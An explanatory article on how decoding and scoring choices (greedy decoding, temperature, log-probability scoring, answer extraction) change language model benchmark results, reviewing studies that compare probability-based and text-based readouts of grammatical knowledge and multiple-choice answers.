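# How decoding and scoring choices change what a language model appears to know or prefer

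## How next-token probabilities become an answer and a score

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and calculates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their replies by repeating this calculation. Researchers, companies and governments test these models with benchmarks (sets of questions with known answers) and with questionnaires about opinions and choices. They report the results as answers and scores, such as a correctly named capital or 63% on an exam. But the model itself produces only a long list of probabilities. The procedure that turns those probabilities into the answer or number an evaluator records is called the readout.

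The choice of readout can change the conclusion. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared six Norwegian models that differ only in their training text. They used two setups that differed in how they posed the questions, adjusted the probabilities and counted success. The two setups ranked the models in largely reverse order, with a Kendall's tau of −0.6 (1 means the same order and −1 the exact opposite). The MADLAD-400 training corpus came first under one setup and last under the other. The readout doesn't explain all of the difference, because the setups also averaged the tasks in different ways. Still, a developer using such evidence to choose training data could make opposite choices depending on the setup.

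### Tokens and the chain rule

The fragments are called tokens. They can be words, parts of words or single characters, depending on the model, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. For every token i in the vocabulary the model computes a raw number, the logit z_i. A standard function, the softmax, then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

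This is the next-token distribution. It depends on all the text so far, so it changes after every token.

A whole reply gets its probability from the chain rule. One multiplies the probability of the first token given the prompt, the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first, and so on to the end. For a prompt x and a reply y of m tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

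The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. No token's probability exceeds 1, so adding a token never raises the product and nearly always lowers it. A reply of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Software avoids such tiny numbers by adding the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities.

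An evaluator can use the same arithmetic to find the probability of a text that the model never wrote. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* how their widely used testing software does this. The program appends a candidate answer to the prompt, runs the model once over the combined string, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.

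A small invented example will serve for everything that follows. Someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model has only four possible replies:

- "Sydney", with probability 0.40
- "Canberra", 0.35
- "It is Canberra", 0.15
- "The capital is Canberra", 0.10

The right answer has a total probability of 0.60, but each wording of it is less probable than the wrong answer. The example treats each reply as if it were a single token. A real model generates replies token by token, which makes the sums more complicated.

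### Decoding: from probabilities to text

Decoding is the step that picks actual tokens. Its simplest form is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. In the example it gives "Sydney" every time, and an evaluator who asked a thousand times would record a thousand wrong answers. (That is the theory. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a self-published book of experiments on small open models, warns that greedy decoding does not always reproduce the same text exactly, because details of the software can change how the numbers come out.)

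Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the mode, the single most probable complete output. Suppose the most probable first token has probability 0.5 but leads to ten equally probable endings, so greedy decoding produces a reply with probability 0.05. Another reply might start with a token of probability 0.3 and continue with certainty, which makes it six times as probable. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial replies at each step, say the five most probable, and choosing among them at the end, but it can still miss the mode.

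Finding the most probable output would not necessarily help. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, note earlier findings that a translation system's most probable output is often the empty string.

Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. In the example, it gives "Sydney" 40% of the time and some form of "Canberra" 60% of the time, so an evaluator who accepts any wording records 60% accuracy for the same model that scored zero under greedy decoding.

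Evaluators and developers usually adjust the probabilities before they draw. The commonest adjustment is temperature, a number T that divides the logits before the softmax:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

p_i(T) is proportional to exp(z_i / T). Setting T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values sharpen them, and higher values flatten them. As T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Applying the formula is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so T = 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. "Sydney" goes from 0.40 to 0.16, and the three forms of "Canberra" go to 0.1225, 0.0225 and 0.01. These four squares add up to 0.315. The correct replies make up 0.155 of that total, so their share after rescaling is about 49%.

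| Reply | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 50.8% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| "Canberra" | 38.9% | 35.0% | 30.7% |
| "It is Canberra" | 7.1% | 15.0% | 20.1% |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 3.2% | 10.0% | 16.4% |
| Any correct wording | 49.2% | 60.0% | 67.2% |

A lower temperature makes this model less accurate because it shifts probability towards the single most probable reply, which is wrong. The right answer's probability is split among three wordings, a problem researchers call "surface form competition". A lower temperature could improve accuracy if the most probable reply were correct.

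Two further adjustments remove improbable tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and draws from those tokens. In the example, k = 2 leaves only "Sydney" and "Canberra", and the chance of a correct reply falls to 47%. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. In the example, p = 0.85 leaves three replies, and the chance of a correct one is 56%.

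Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because both obvious methods failed on GPT-2. Beam search got stuck repeating the name of a university, and unrestricted sampling drifted into nonsense. The researchers attributed the nonsense to thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up often.

GPT-2 was a base model, one trained only to predict text. Instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to answer requests in conversation, are less sensitive to the choice of decoding method. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a Llama 2 base model and its chat version on Python programming problems under fourteen decoding methods. The base model's score ranged from 7.8% to 21.2%, and the chat version's from 16.0% to 21.6%. The paper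 partly attributes the chat version's narrower range to its concentrating probability on fewer tokens, which reduces the decoding method's effect on the output.

Changing the sampling method could still reverse the ranking of two models. On the same problems, Shi and colleagues found CodeLlama 7.6 points ahead of Qwen under top-k sampling but 2.2 points behind under another method of cutting off improbable tokens. These models are all from 2023, and the effect may not be the same size in current ones.

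### Scoring fixed options

An evaluator can also skip decoding and use log-probability scoring, which compares the probabilities a model gives to a fixed list of candidate answers and treats the most probable one as the model's answer. This method suits base models, which may give the right answer a high probability but not generate it in a usable form. It requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial services hide, as Biderman and colleagues point out.

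First-token scoring takes the least computation of the scoring methods. The prompt labels the options A to D, and the evaluator reads the probability of each letter as the first token of the reply. Only these four probabilities are compared, so the model gets the point if the correct letter is the most probable of the four, even if an unrelated word is more probable still.

The method also assumes that the answer letter comes first, and scores can be badly wrong when it doesn't. Verma scored a Qwen3 model on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and got between 75% and 77% with three compatible methods. First-token scoring with a chat template (the markup that wraps a conversation for an instruction-tuned model) gave 21.1%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Verma attributes this to the template, which did not reliably put the answer letter in the position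 that the scoring program read.

Whole-answer scoring adds up the log-probabilities of every token in each candidate. If the candidates in the example are "Sydney" and "Canberra", "Sydney" wins with a probability of 0.40 to 0.35. The comparison leaves out the 0.25 that belongs to longer wordings of the right answer.

Evaluators often correct scores for length, because longer candidates tend to score lower, or for how common an answer is regardless of the question. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, lists four options: making no correction, dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, dividing it by the number of characters, and subtracting the answer's log-probability without the question. The choice can change the result. "Sydney" has the higher log-probability before correction, but dividing by the number of letters gives −0.153 for "Sydney" and −0.131 for "Canberra",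 so "Canberra" wins.

A model's score also depends on whether the prompt includes the answer options. In the cloze format, the prompt has only the question, and the evaluator scores each answer text as a continuation. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options, and the evaluator scores their letters. A hybrid format lists the options but scores their full text. Biderman and colleagues compared the cloze and multiple-choice formats on school science questions with several base models. Switching from cloze to multiple-choice lowered Falcon-7B's accuracy from 40.2% to 25.9%, about the level of chance, but raised Mistral-7B's from 50.1% to 72.4%.

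The evaluator then computes a score from the option probabilities. Accuracy is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so the example scores 0. Qian and colleagues also use the probability of the correct option, here 0.35, and its share of the listed options' total probability, here 0.35 out of 0.75, or 47%. These two scores change gradually as a model improves during training, while accuracy on a question stays at 0 until the correct option becomes the most probable.

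In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a leaderboard on which the LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU than their developers had reported. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between three programs for running the test. One compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, one had the model generate a letter, and one compared the probabilities of the full answers. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6%, 63.7% and 48.8% respectively. It scored almost eight points higher than Falcon-40B under letter probabilities but almost four points lower under full-answer probabilities. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference. The maintainers of the full-answer program later changed it to match the original letter-based test.

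### Free generation and answer extraction

In free generation, the model writes its own reply using any of the decoding methods above, and a grader marks it. This is closer to ordinary use, but it introduces its own choices.

One decoding choice is when to stop. Generation ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit that the evaluator sets. Verma ran a small Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with limits of 8 and 1,024 tokens. Accuracy rose from 0.08% to 93.18% because the shorter limit had cut off almost every reply before it reached a result. With reasoning mode on, the model wrote out long working first, and a limit of 256 tokens left no room for an answer.

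A finished reply can run to several paragraphs, so the grader has to find the answer in it, a step called answer extraction. This is usually done with a regular expression, a pattern that can pick out, for instance, a single letter after the words "the answer is". The procedure in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tries five such patterns in order on multiple-choice replies and falls back on a looser search if none matches. It then sends the question and the reply to a second, smaller language model, which returns the letter. When the two methods disagree, the second model's letter counts, so the answer recorded for the first model then depends on how the second model's output is read.

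In the example, an extractor that accepts only the bare word "Canberra" rejects "It is Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". At temperature 1, the model scores 35% with this strict extractor and 60% with a lenient one. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the strict score to 39% but lowers the lenient score to 49%. Two evaluators testing the same model could therefore calculate their scores correctly and still disagree about whether a lower temperature helps or hurts.

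Real extractors can differ by at least as much. Verma saved one set of mathematics replies and scored it with three rules. Taking the last number in the reply gave 90.4%. Taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.9%, and a looser search for phrases such as "final answer" gave 54.6%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

The errors also affect some models more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, on an easy science benchmark, a regular expression found no answer in 98.7% of the replies from the smallest EuroLLM model, while this happened with none of the replies from the two larger ones. A low score for the small model would be weak evidence about its knowledge of science, because the regular expression could hardly ever find an answer to mark.

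### Why the output does not reveal the distribution

Most of these steps discard information that can't be recovered from the output. Suppose one model gives "Canberra" 0.51 and "Sydney" 0.49, while another gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Greedy decoding always outputs "Canberra" for both. On a benchmark of such questions, both models would score 100%. A model that gave the correct answer 0.49 and a wrong answer 0.51 on every question would score 0%, even though its probabilities are much closer to the first model's than the second model's are.

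Greedy decoding gives the same output for every distribution in which "Canberra" has the highest probability, so many different models could have produced that output. Other readouts lose different information. Comparing two options by their relative probabilities gives 53% to 47% whether the original probabilities were 0.40 and 0.35 or 0.004 and 0.0035, though in the second case the model would almost never produce either option. A lenient extractor hides how probability is divided among different wordings of an answer. Truncation sets some probabilities to zero, erasing their original values.

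Temperature on its own is an exception because someone who has all the adjusted probabilities and knows T can raise each to the power T, rescale, and recover the originals. Evaluators who see only text have to estimate the adjusted probabilities by drawing many replies, and the estimates improve slowly. With a hundred draws from the example, the measured share of correct answers would fall within about ten percentage points of the true 60% about 95% of the time.

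People who evaluate models disagree about which readout to trust. Some consider the probabilities the best evidence of what a model knows, since 0.60 of the probability was on Canberra regardless of what greedy decoding printed. Others trust the text, because that is what users get. A third group thinks any one output is too small a sample and wants evaluators to measure the distribution of answers over many draws. A fourth attributes a score to the whole procedure, not to the model alone. Consistent with this last view, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found that one model scored 0.3% when the marking rule required an exact match and 80.0% when a matching beginning was enough.

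## The view that probabilities show what a model knows

The argument for trusting probabilities is that a language model computes them itself, before any decoding. For example, to test whether a model has learned that "keys" takes a plural verb, an evaluator can give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is".

The usual alternative is to ask the model directly. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call this a metalinguistic prompt, meaning a question about language that the model has to answer in language. One of their examples quotes the same five words and asks which word is most likely to come next. To answer correctly, the model has to know the agreement rule, but it also has to process the question, apply the rule to the quoted words and report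 the result. If it fails at any of these steps, it gives a wrong answer even if it has learned the rule well, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a thought experiment. A model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical" would learn the same sentence structures as any other model, but it couldn't answer the question "Is this sentence grammatical?"

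Linguists have long distinguished competence, the knowledge a speaker has, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to sentences and its performance in how it responds to prompts. The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction doesn't apply to models. Katzir reasoned that people who make mistakes can correct themselves given more time, but a model computes the same probabilities from the same text every time, so its errors show what it lacks. Hu and Levy reply that a model can fail to use information when answering a question about a sentence, even though that information affects the probability it gives the sentence.

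### Direct measurement against questions

Hu and Levy compared the two approaches on four tasks.

| Task | Direct measurement | Question put to the model | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Probability of the true last word | Which word comes next? | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items |
| Word comparison | "The archer released the arrow" against "…the interview" | Which of these two words is more likely? | 395 pairs |
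| Sentence judgment | "Every child has studied" against "Every child have studied" | Is this a good sentence of English? | 735 pairs, one sentence at a time |
| Sentence comparison | As for sentence judgment | Which of these two sentences is better? | The same 735 pairs, shown together |

Each question came in three wordings: a short question just before the sentence, an instruction addressed to a "helpful writing assistant", and a longer form that put extra text between the sentence and the answer. The researchers read the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No", instead of having the models write replies. Both sides of the comparison therefore used log-probability scoring, so any difference came from asking the question, not from decoding or answer extraction.

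They tested three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The direct method nearly always did best. In word prediction, though, the smallest Flan-T5 did best with the instruction, and in word comparison, the two GPT-3.5 models did fairly well with the longest question. Models that scored above chance on the questions did better when they saw both sentences of a pair together.

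The researchers then checked whether the two methods agreed item by item. For each pair, they calculated the difference in log-probability between the right and wrong options under the direct method and under each question, then correlated the two sets of differences. For word prediction, they instead correlated the probabilities of the true word. The correlation generally weakened as the task became less like predicting the next word and as the question's wording became less like the plain sentence.

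One of the four comparisons, sentence judgment, is uneven because the direct method only had to rank two sentences, while the question required a correct verdict on each sentence alone. Sentence comparison removes this advantage, and the direct method still generally did better in English. But in a small Chinese follow-up with one GPT-3.5 model, the direct method got 60% of sentence comparisons right and asking the model got 80%. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may have needed the extra Chinese text in the prompt before it could score a Chinese sentence properly.

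They conclude only that failing a question isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. They don't reject prompting in general, since some questions have no obvious translation into a probability comparison. Measuring probabilities directly also requires access that companies can withdraw. Two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the probability of arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

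### Why the extra demands hurt small models most

Psychologists who study children face a similar problem. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether task demands hinder the least capable models most, as they do young children.

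They tested 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction and grammar, they compared measuring the model's probabilities directly with asking it questions, much as in the earlier study. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared free generation with choosing between fixed answers. Choosing is less demanding because the correct answer only has to be more probable than the listed alternatives, whereas in free generation it competes with everything else the model could write.

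The less demanding method generally gave better results, and its advantage shrank as models grew. Statistical tests supported this pattern for number puzzles (p = 0.009), grammar (p = 0.046) and word prediction (p = 0.005). Larger models may be better at interpreting the question, or at keeping an intermediate result available while processing later text. The study did not look inside the models to check these informal explanations.

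The exception was a set of trick problems. In one, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50. Larger models strongly favoured the tempting answers, so an easier test format didn't uncover hidden ability. There was no statistically reliable link between model size and the advantage of the easier format.

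Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, at ten points during its training. On number puzzles and word prediction, the model performed well earlier in training when tested with the less demanding method. A claim that an ability "emerges" at a certain size or stage of training therefore depends partly on how the ability is measured. In 2024, Kauf and colleagues compared how base and instruction-tuned models estimate whether a described event is plausible. Hu and Frank list that work among several studies in which prompts and direct probabilities gave different results.

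### Two verdicts on the same sentences

A dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* shows how much this choice can change a conclusion. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested three OpenAI models on 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight features of grammar such as the order of adjectives. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence and marked the 2,400 written answers.

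The models were right 57.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They answered yes in 74.7% of cases, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. On average, about two of the ten answers to a sentence differed from the majority. Taking the majority answer for each sentence didn't help, because it pushed the share of yes answers up to 85%. Eighty native speakers who judged the same sentences were far more accurate on the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules of grammar.

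Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reached the opposite conclusion. For each sentence, they wrote a second one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, which made the two a minimal pair. They checked whether a model gave the grammatical version a higher probability. Accuracy was at or near 100% for every feature except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired won was stolen". People also did badly on these sentences, with 47.1% accuracy.

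The less probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the fewer people accepted it. The correlation was −0.74 for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for its text-davinci-003. Some of the human "errors" looked like real differences in usage. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study had marked as ungrammatical.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had changed two things at once. They read probabilities instead of written answers, and compared two versions of a sentence instead of judging one. A further test in the same article helps separate the effects of these changes. The human participants had pressed C for correct or N for not correct, while the models had answered freely, so the researchers gave the models the humans' instructions.

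| Readout | Result |
|---|---|
| Free answer about one sentence (Dentella and colleagues) | text-davinci-002 59.0%, text-davinci-003 55.6%, ChatGPT 57.0% |
| Reply of C or N about one sentence (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues) | Both davinci models near chance; GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 above the human score |
| Probabilities of two matched sentences (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues) | At or near 100%, except for centre embedding |

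The older models could rank the pairs but couldn't reliably judge single sentences, even with the same instructions as the humans. The newer models could judge single sentences reliably. The original finding was therefore partly true of the older models, but it was about their answers to a question, and it did not hold for GPT-4.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object in *Reply to Hu et al* that the re-analysis replaced absolute judgments of single sentences with relative judgments of pairs, and that it added new sentences to the original set. People can tell that a sentence is wrong without seeing a corrected version next to it. The critics argue that if probability reveals grammar, grammatical sentences should fall above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it.

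The objection identifies a real difference between the tests. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after every grammatical sentence and 0.7 after every ungrammatical one. It would answer "yes" every time and score 50% on single sentences, but comparing the two probabilities within each pair would give it a score of 100%. The model's probabilities distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones but its answers do not, and each side of the dispute measured one of the two.

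### What a sentence's probability can show

A sentence's probability depends on more than its grammar. Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", was grammatical but very improbable. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues set out to explain why comparing pairs of sentences can still work when a probability threshold fails.

They treat each string of words s as the result of two things: a message m that someone wants to express, and whether the person puts it into words correctly (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of the string is the sum over all the ways in which it could have come about:

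P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over every m and g

Suppose that each message has exactly one correct wording and that errors are rare, with a probability of about ε. Nearly all the probability of a grammatical sentence then comes from its own message, m*:

log P(s) ≈ log P(m*)

For an ungrammatical version s′ that is one error away, the approximation is

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m*) + log ε + log A

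A is a correction for the number of errors a writer could have made and for the probabilities of similar messages. The derivation treats it as roughly constant. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the message:

log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ −log ε − log A

The difference within a pair therefore reflects only the error, while the probability of a single sentence depends heavily on its subject. Suppose an error makes any sentence a thousand times less probable. A common message might have a probability of 10⁻⁸ when correctly worded and 10⁻¹¹ with an error, and a rare message 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁵. The grammatical version is more probable in both pairs. But the common message with an error is still ten times as probable as the rare message without one, so no threshold can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The researchers found that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon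 emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

The researchers derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using models from GPT-2 to Llama-3-70B:

- The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together. They did, and the link was generally weaker when the two sentences were less similar in meaning.
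- The difference in probability within a pair should match the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. The two were correlated in both languages. The match weakened for less similar pairs in English, but not clearly in Chinese.
- Once the pairs are broken up, probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. The measure here was the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. On matched pairs, the models were right about 80% of the time.

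Some of these results are better evidence of grammatical knowledge than others. A model that had learned no grammar could satisfy the first prediction, because two sentences that share nearly all their words tend to have similar probabilities. It could also satisfy the third, since the critics expect poor separation from such a model. The correlation with human judgments and the 80% accuracy on pairs are stronger evidence. But 80% is well short of the near-perfect scores in the 2024 re-analysis, and only a little above the best result for unmatched sentences. Some of the shortfall may come from badly matched pairs and some from rules the models haven't learned, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

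Critics have also looked for cases in which probability responds to something other than grammar. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compares 50 ordinary sentences with altered versions, including some that are grammatical but less frequent. If probability measured grammar, the ungrammatical versions should produce the largest drop. The paper concludes that probabilities are not a reliable guide. One of its strange but possible sentences involves tears as food. On Hu, Wilcox and colleagues' account, such a sentence should be improbable because hardly anyone has reason to write it. Both sides can therefore accept that raw probability does not measure grammaticality, but they still disagree about whether a controlled comparison is a fair test. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues hold that a test has to suit what it tests, just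 as a Rubik's cube would be a poor test of a squirrel's intelligence.

Grammar also suits this method because the exact wording is what is being tested. A fact such as the capital of Australia can be worded in many ways, and those wordings compete with each other for probability, a problem called surface form competition.

### Rare words and instruction-tuned models

If a comparison within pairs really cancels out the subject matter, it should still work with unfamiliar vocabulary. White and Arase (2026) tested this in *FreqBLiMP* by rebuilding BLiMP, a standard collection of minimal pairs covering 67 patterns of English grammar. They made three versions with common, rare and very rare words, each containing 67,000 pairs. Words in the rarest version occur less than about once in six million words of text. One such pair is "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and "The jockeys antagonize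 these reformist".

Rare words made sentences much less probable in all seven base models, but accuracy on the pairs was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with very rare words than with common ones. This supports comparing the sentences within each pair rather than judging each sentence against a fixed probability threshold.

The losses are larger than average where the answer depends on knowing a particular word. To reject "Splicers weren't flounced", for example, a model must have learned that "flounce" doesn't normally take an object. In one set of passive sentences like this, accuracy fell by about 14 points.

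White and Arase also used a yes/no readout. They asked whether each sentence was acceptable, read the probability of "Yes", and counted a pair as correct if that probability was higher for the grammatical sentence. Because this is also a comparison, a general tendency to say yes doesn't lower accuracy. The two readouts sometimes differed on where rare words lower accuracy. For sentences that test whether a verb can go without its object, rare words lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, from 66.6%, under sentence probabilities, and by 14.4 points, from 87.0%, under the yes/no readout.

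Some of the decline comes from the test sentences. Three native speakers judged a sample of 720 pairs. In the patterns where models got worse, the speakers couldn't decide on 15.6% of the pairs with common words and 32.5% of those with very rare words. Keeping only pairs on which at least two speakers chose the intended answer reduced the models' yes/no decline from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

Comparing the readouts across models raises the most serious problem for this view. The figures below are averages over all three versions of the test.

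| Model | Sentence probabilities | Yes/no probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, base | 77.3% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, base | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 75.3% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | 75.2% | 87.2% |

The old argument holds for the small Gemma model, which ranks sentences well by probability but performs close to chance when asked about them. All the larger models in the table do better when asked than when their probabilities are measured directly. Hu and Frank had found that the advantage of direct measurement shrinks as models get larger, and in these results it becomes a disadvantage.

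Instruction tuning can widen the difference between the two scoring methods. Tuning lowered the large Gemma model's score by 18.5 points when measured by sentence probabilities, leaving it far behind the small Gemma model. When measured by yes/no probabilities, its score rose by 7.2 points to the highest of any model in the study. Qwen's sentence-probability score fell much less, and Llama's rose slightly. White and Arase suggest that after tuning, the probability of a bare sentence may partly reflect the format of conversation rather than grammar. Consistent with this, placing "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence raised the tuned Gemma model's score from 58.9% to 66.2%, still far below its yes/no result.

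The figures show that evaluators have to choose which probabilities to read, and that Hu and Levy's caution about questions also applies to sentence probabilities. A score of 58.9% would have been poor evidence that the tuned Gemma model lacked grammatical knowledge. Because both columns report probabilities, the figures don't show that written answers are the better evidence.

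## The view that the text a model writes is what counts

The simplest reason to grade the text a chatbot writes is that users see only the text. If a reply is wrong or is a refusal, it doesn't help them that the model gave the right option a high probability. A more technical reason is that the probabilities evaluators usually read may be for a kind of reply that an instruction-tuned model hardly ever writes.

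Suppose a multiple-choice prompt asks for the capital of Australia, with Sydney as option A and Canberra as option B. The model's reply starts with "Sure" with probability 0.90, with "A" with probability 0.06 and with "B" with probability 0.03. First-token scoring compares the two letters and records Sydney. But suppose that 80% of the replies starting with "Sure" go on to choose Canberra, and that a reply starting with a letter sticks to that letter. Then

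P(reply chooses B) ≈ 0.03 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.75

The model would choose Canberra in about three replies out of four, but first-token scoring covers only the 9% of replies that start with a letter. The same problem occurs when a model usually opens with a refusal. Comparing the probabilities of two whole sentences, as Hu and Levy did, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how a reply begins.

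### How often the first token and the text disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured the disagreement in six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, using MMLU and 414 questions from American opinion surveys. For each question, they recorded the option letter with the highest first-token probability and the option given in the model's reply under greedy decoding. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two answers differ. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders and averaged the results.

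A simple search for an option letter correctly identified the chosen option in only 55% of the survey replies used for testing. The researchers therefore trained a small model on replies they had labelled by hand, and it reached 99%. With the simple search, many apparent mismatches would have been extraction errors.

On the survey questions, the mismatch rate for Llama 2 fell from 66.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model to 13.3% in the 70-billion-parameter one. The Mistral models generally had lower rates. Refusals were a major cause of mismatches. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 51.4% of the time, either by choosing an option labelled "Refused" or by writing that it had no personal opinions, while the largest refused less than 10% of the time. But a considerable share of the mismatches did not involve refusals. One model, told to give only a single letter, began with "Sure!" and a clause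 of explanation before naming its option.

Telling the models to start with a single letter lowered the mismatch rate in five of the six but did not solve the problem. Showing them a sample question and answer worked less well than that instruction in five of the six. The sample ended with "Answer: C", and Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was then C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the single-letter instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly. When the researchers changed the sample answer to "A/B/C", both the first-token and written answers shifted towards A and B, so the written answers also depended on the prompt to some extent.

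*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from the same group, added Google's Gemma 7B. The table combines the two papers' MMLU results, all obtained by prompting the models for a single letter.

| Instruction-tuned model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% (43.1% in the second paper) |
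| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Every model scored higher when the evaluator read its text than under first-token scoring, and the difference was largest where the mismatch rate was high. The six models in the first paper rank in the same order under both methods, but Gemma goes from ten points behind Llama 2 13B under first-token scoring to about three points ahead on its text.

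Accuracy also hides most of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B's two sets of answers differ on more than half the questions, but their accuracy differs by only six to eight points. Many of the mismatches must be between two different wrong answers, or cancel out because each readout is right on some questions the other gets wrong.

Gemma's first-token score is low partly because its replies usually start with the word "Answer:" rather than the answer itself. When the researchers used the third token instead, the results were slightly more stable across altered versions of the questions, but still less stable than the written answers.

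They tested stability by reordering the options, misspelling words and changing the word order. They measured how much a model's answers varied by their entropy, which is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if it splits evenly between two options. Reordering the options had the largest effect. Llama 2 7B's answers then had an entropy of 1.04 under first-token scoring and 0.68 in the text it wrote, and Gemma's had 0.87 and 0.56. Adding three more options ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know") changed the first-token answer on up to nearly 70% of questions in the Llama 2 and Gemma models, far more than it changed the text answer.

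Wang and colleagues tried to correct the probabilities with PriDe, an established method that estimates a model's general preference for particular letters and removes it. In Gemma and Llama 2 7B, the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, the written answers were still less biased towards particular letters than the corrected probabilities.

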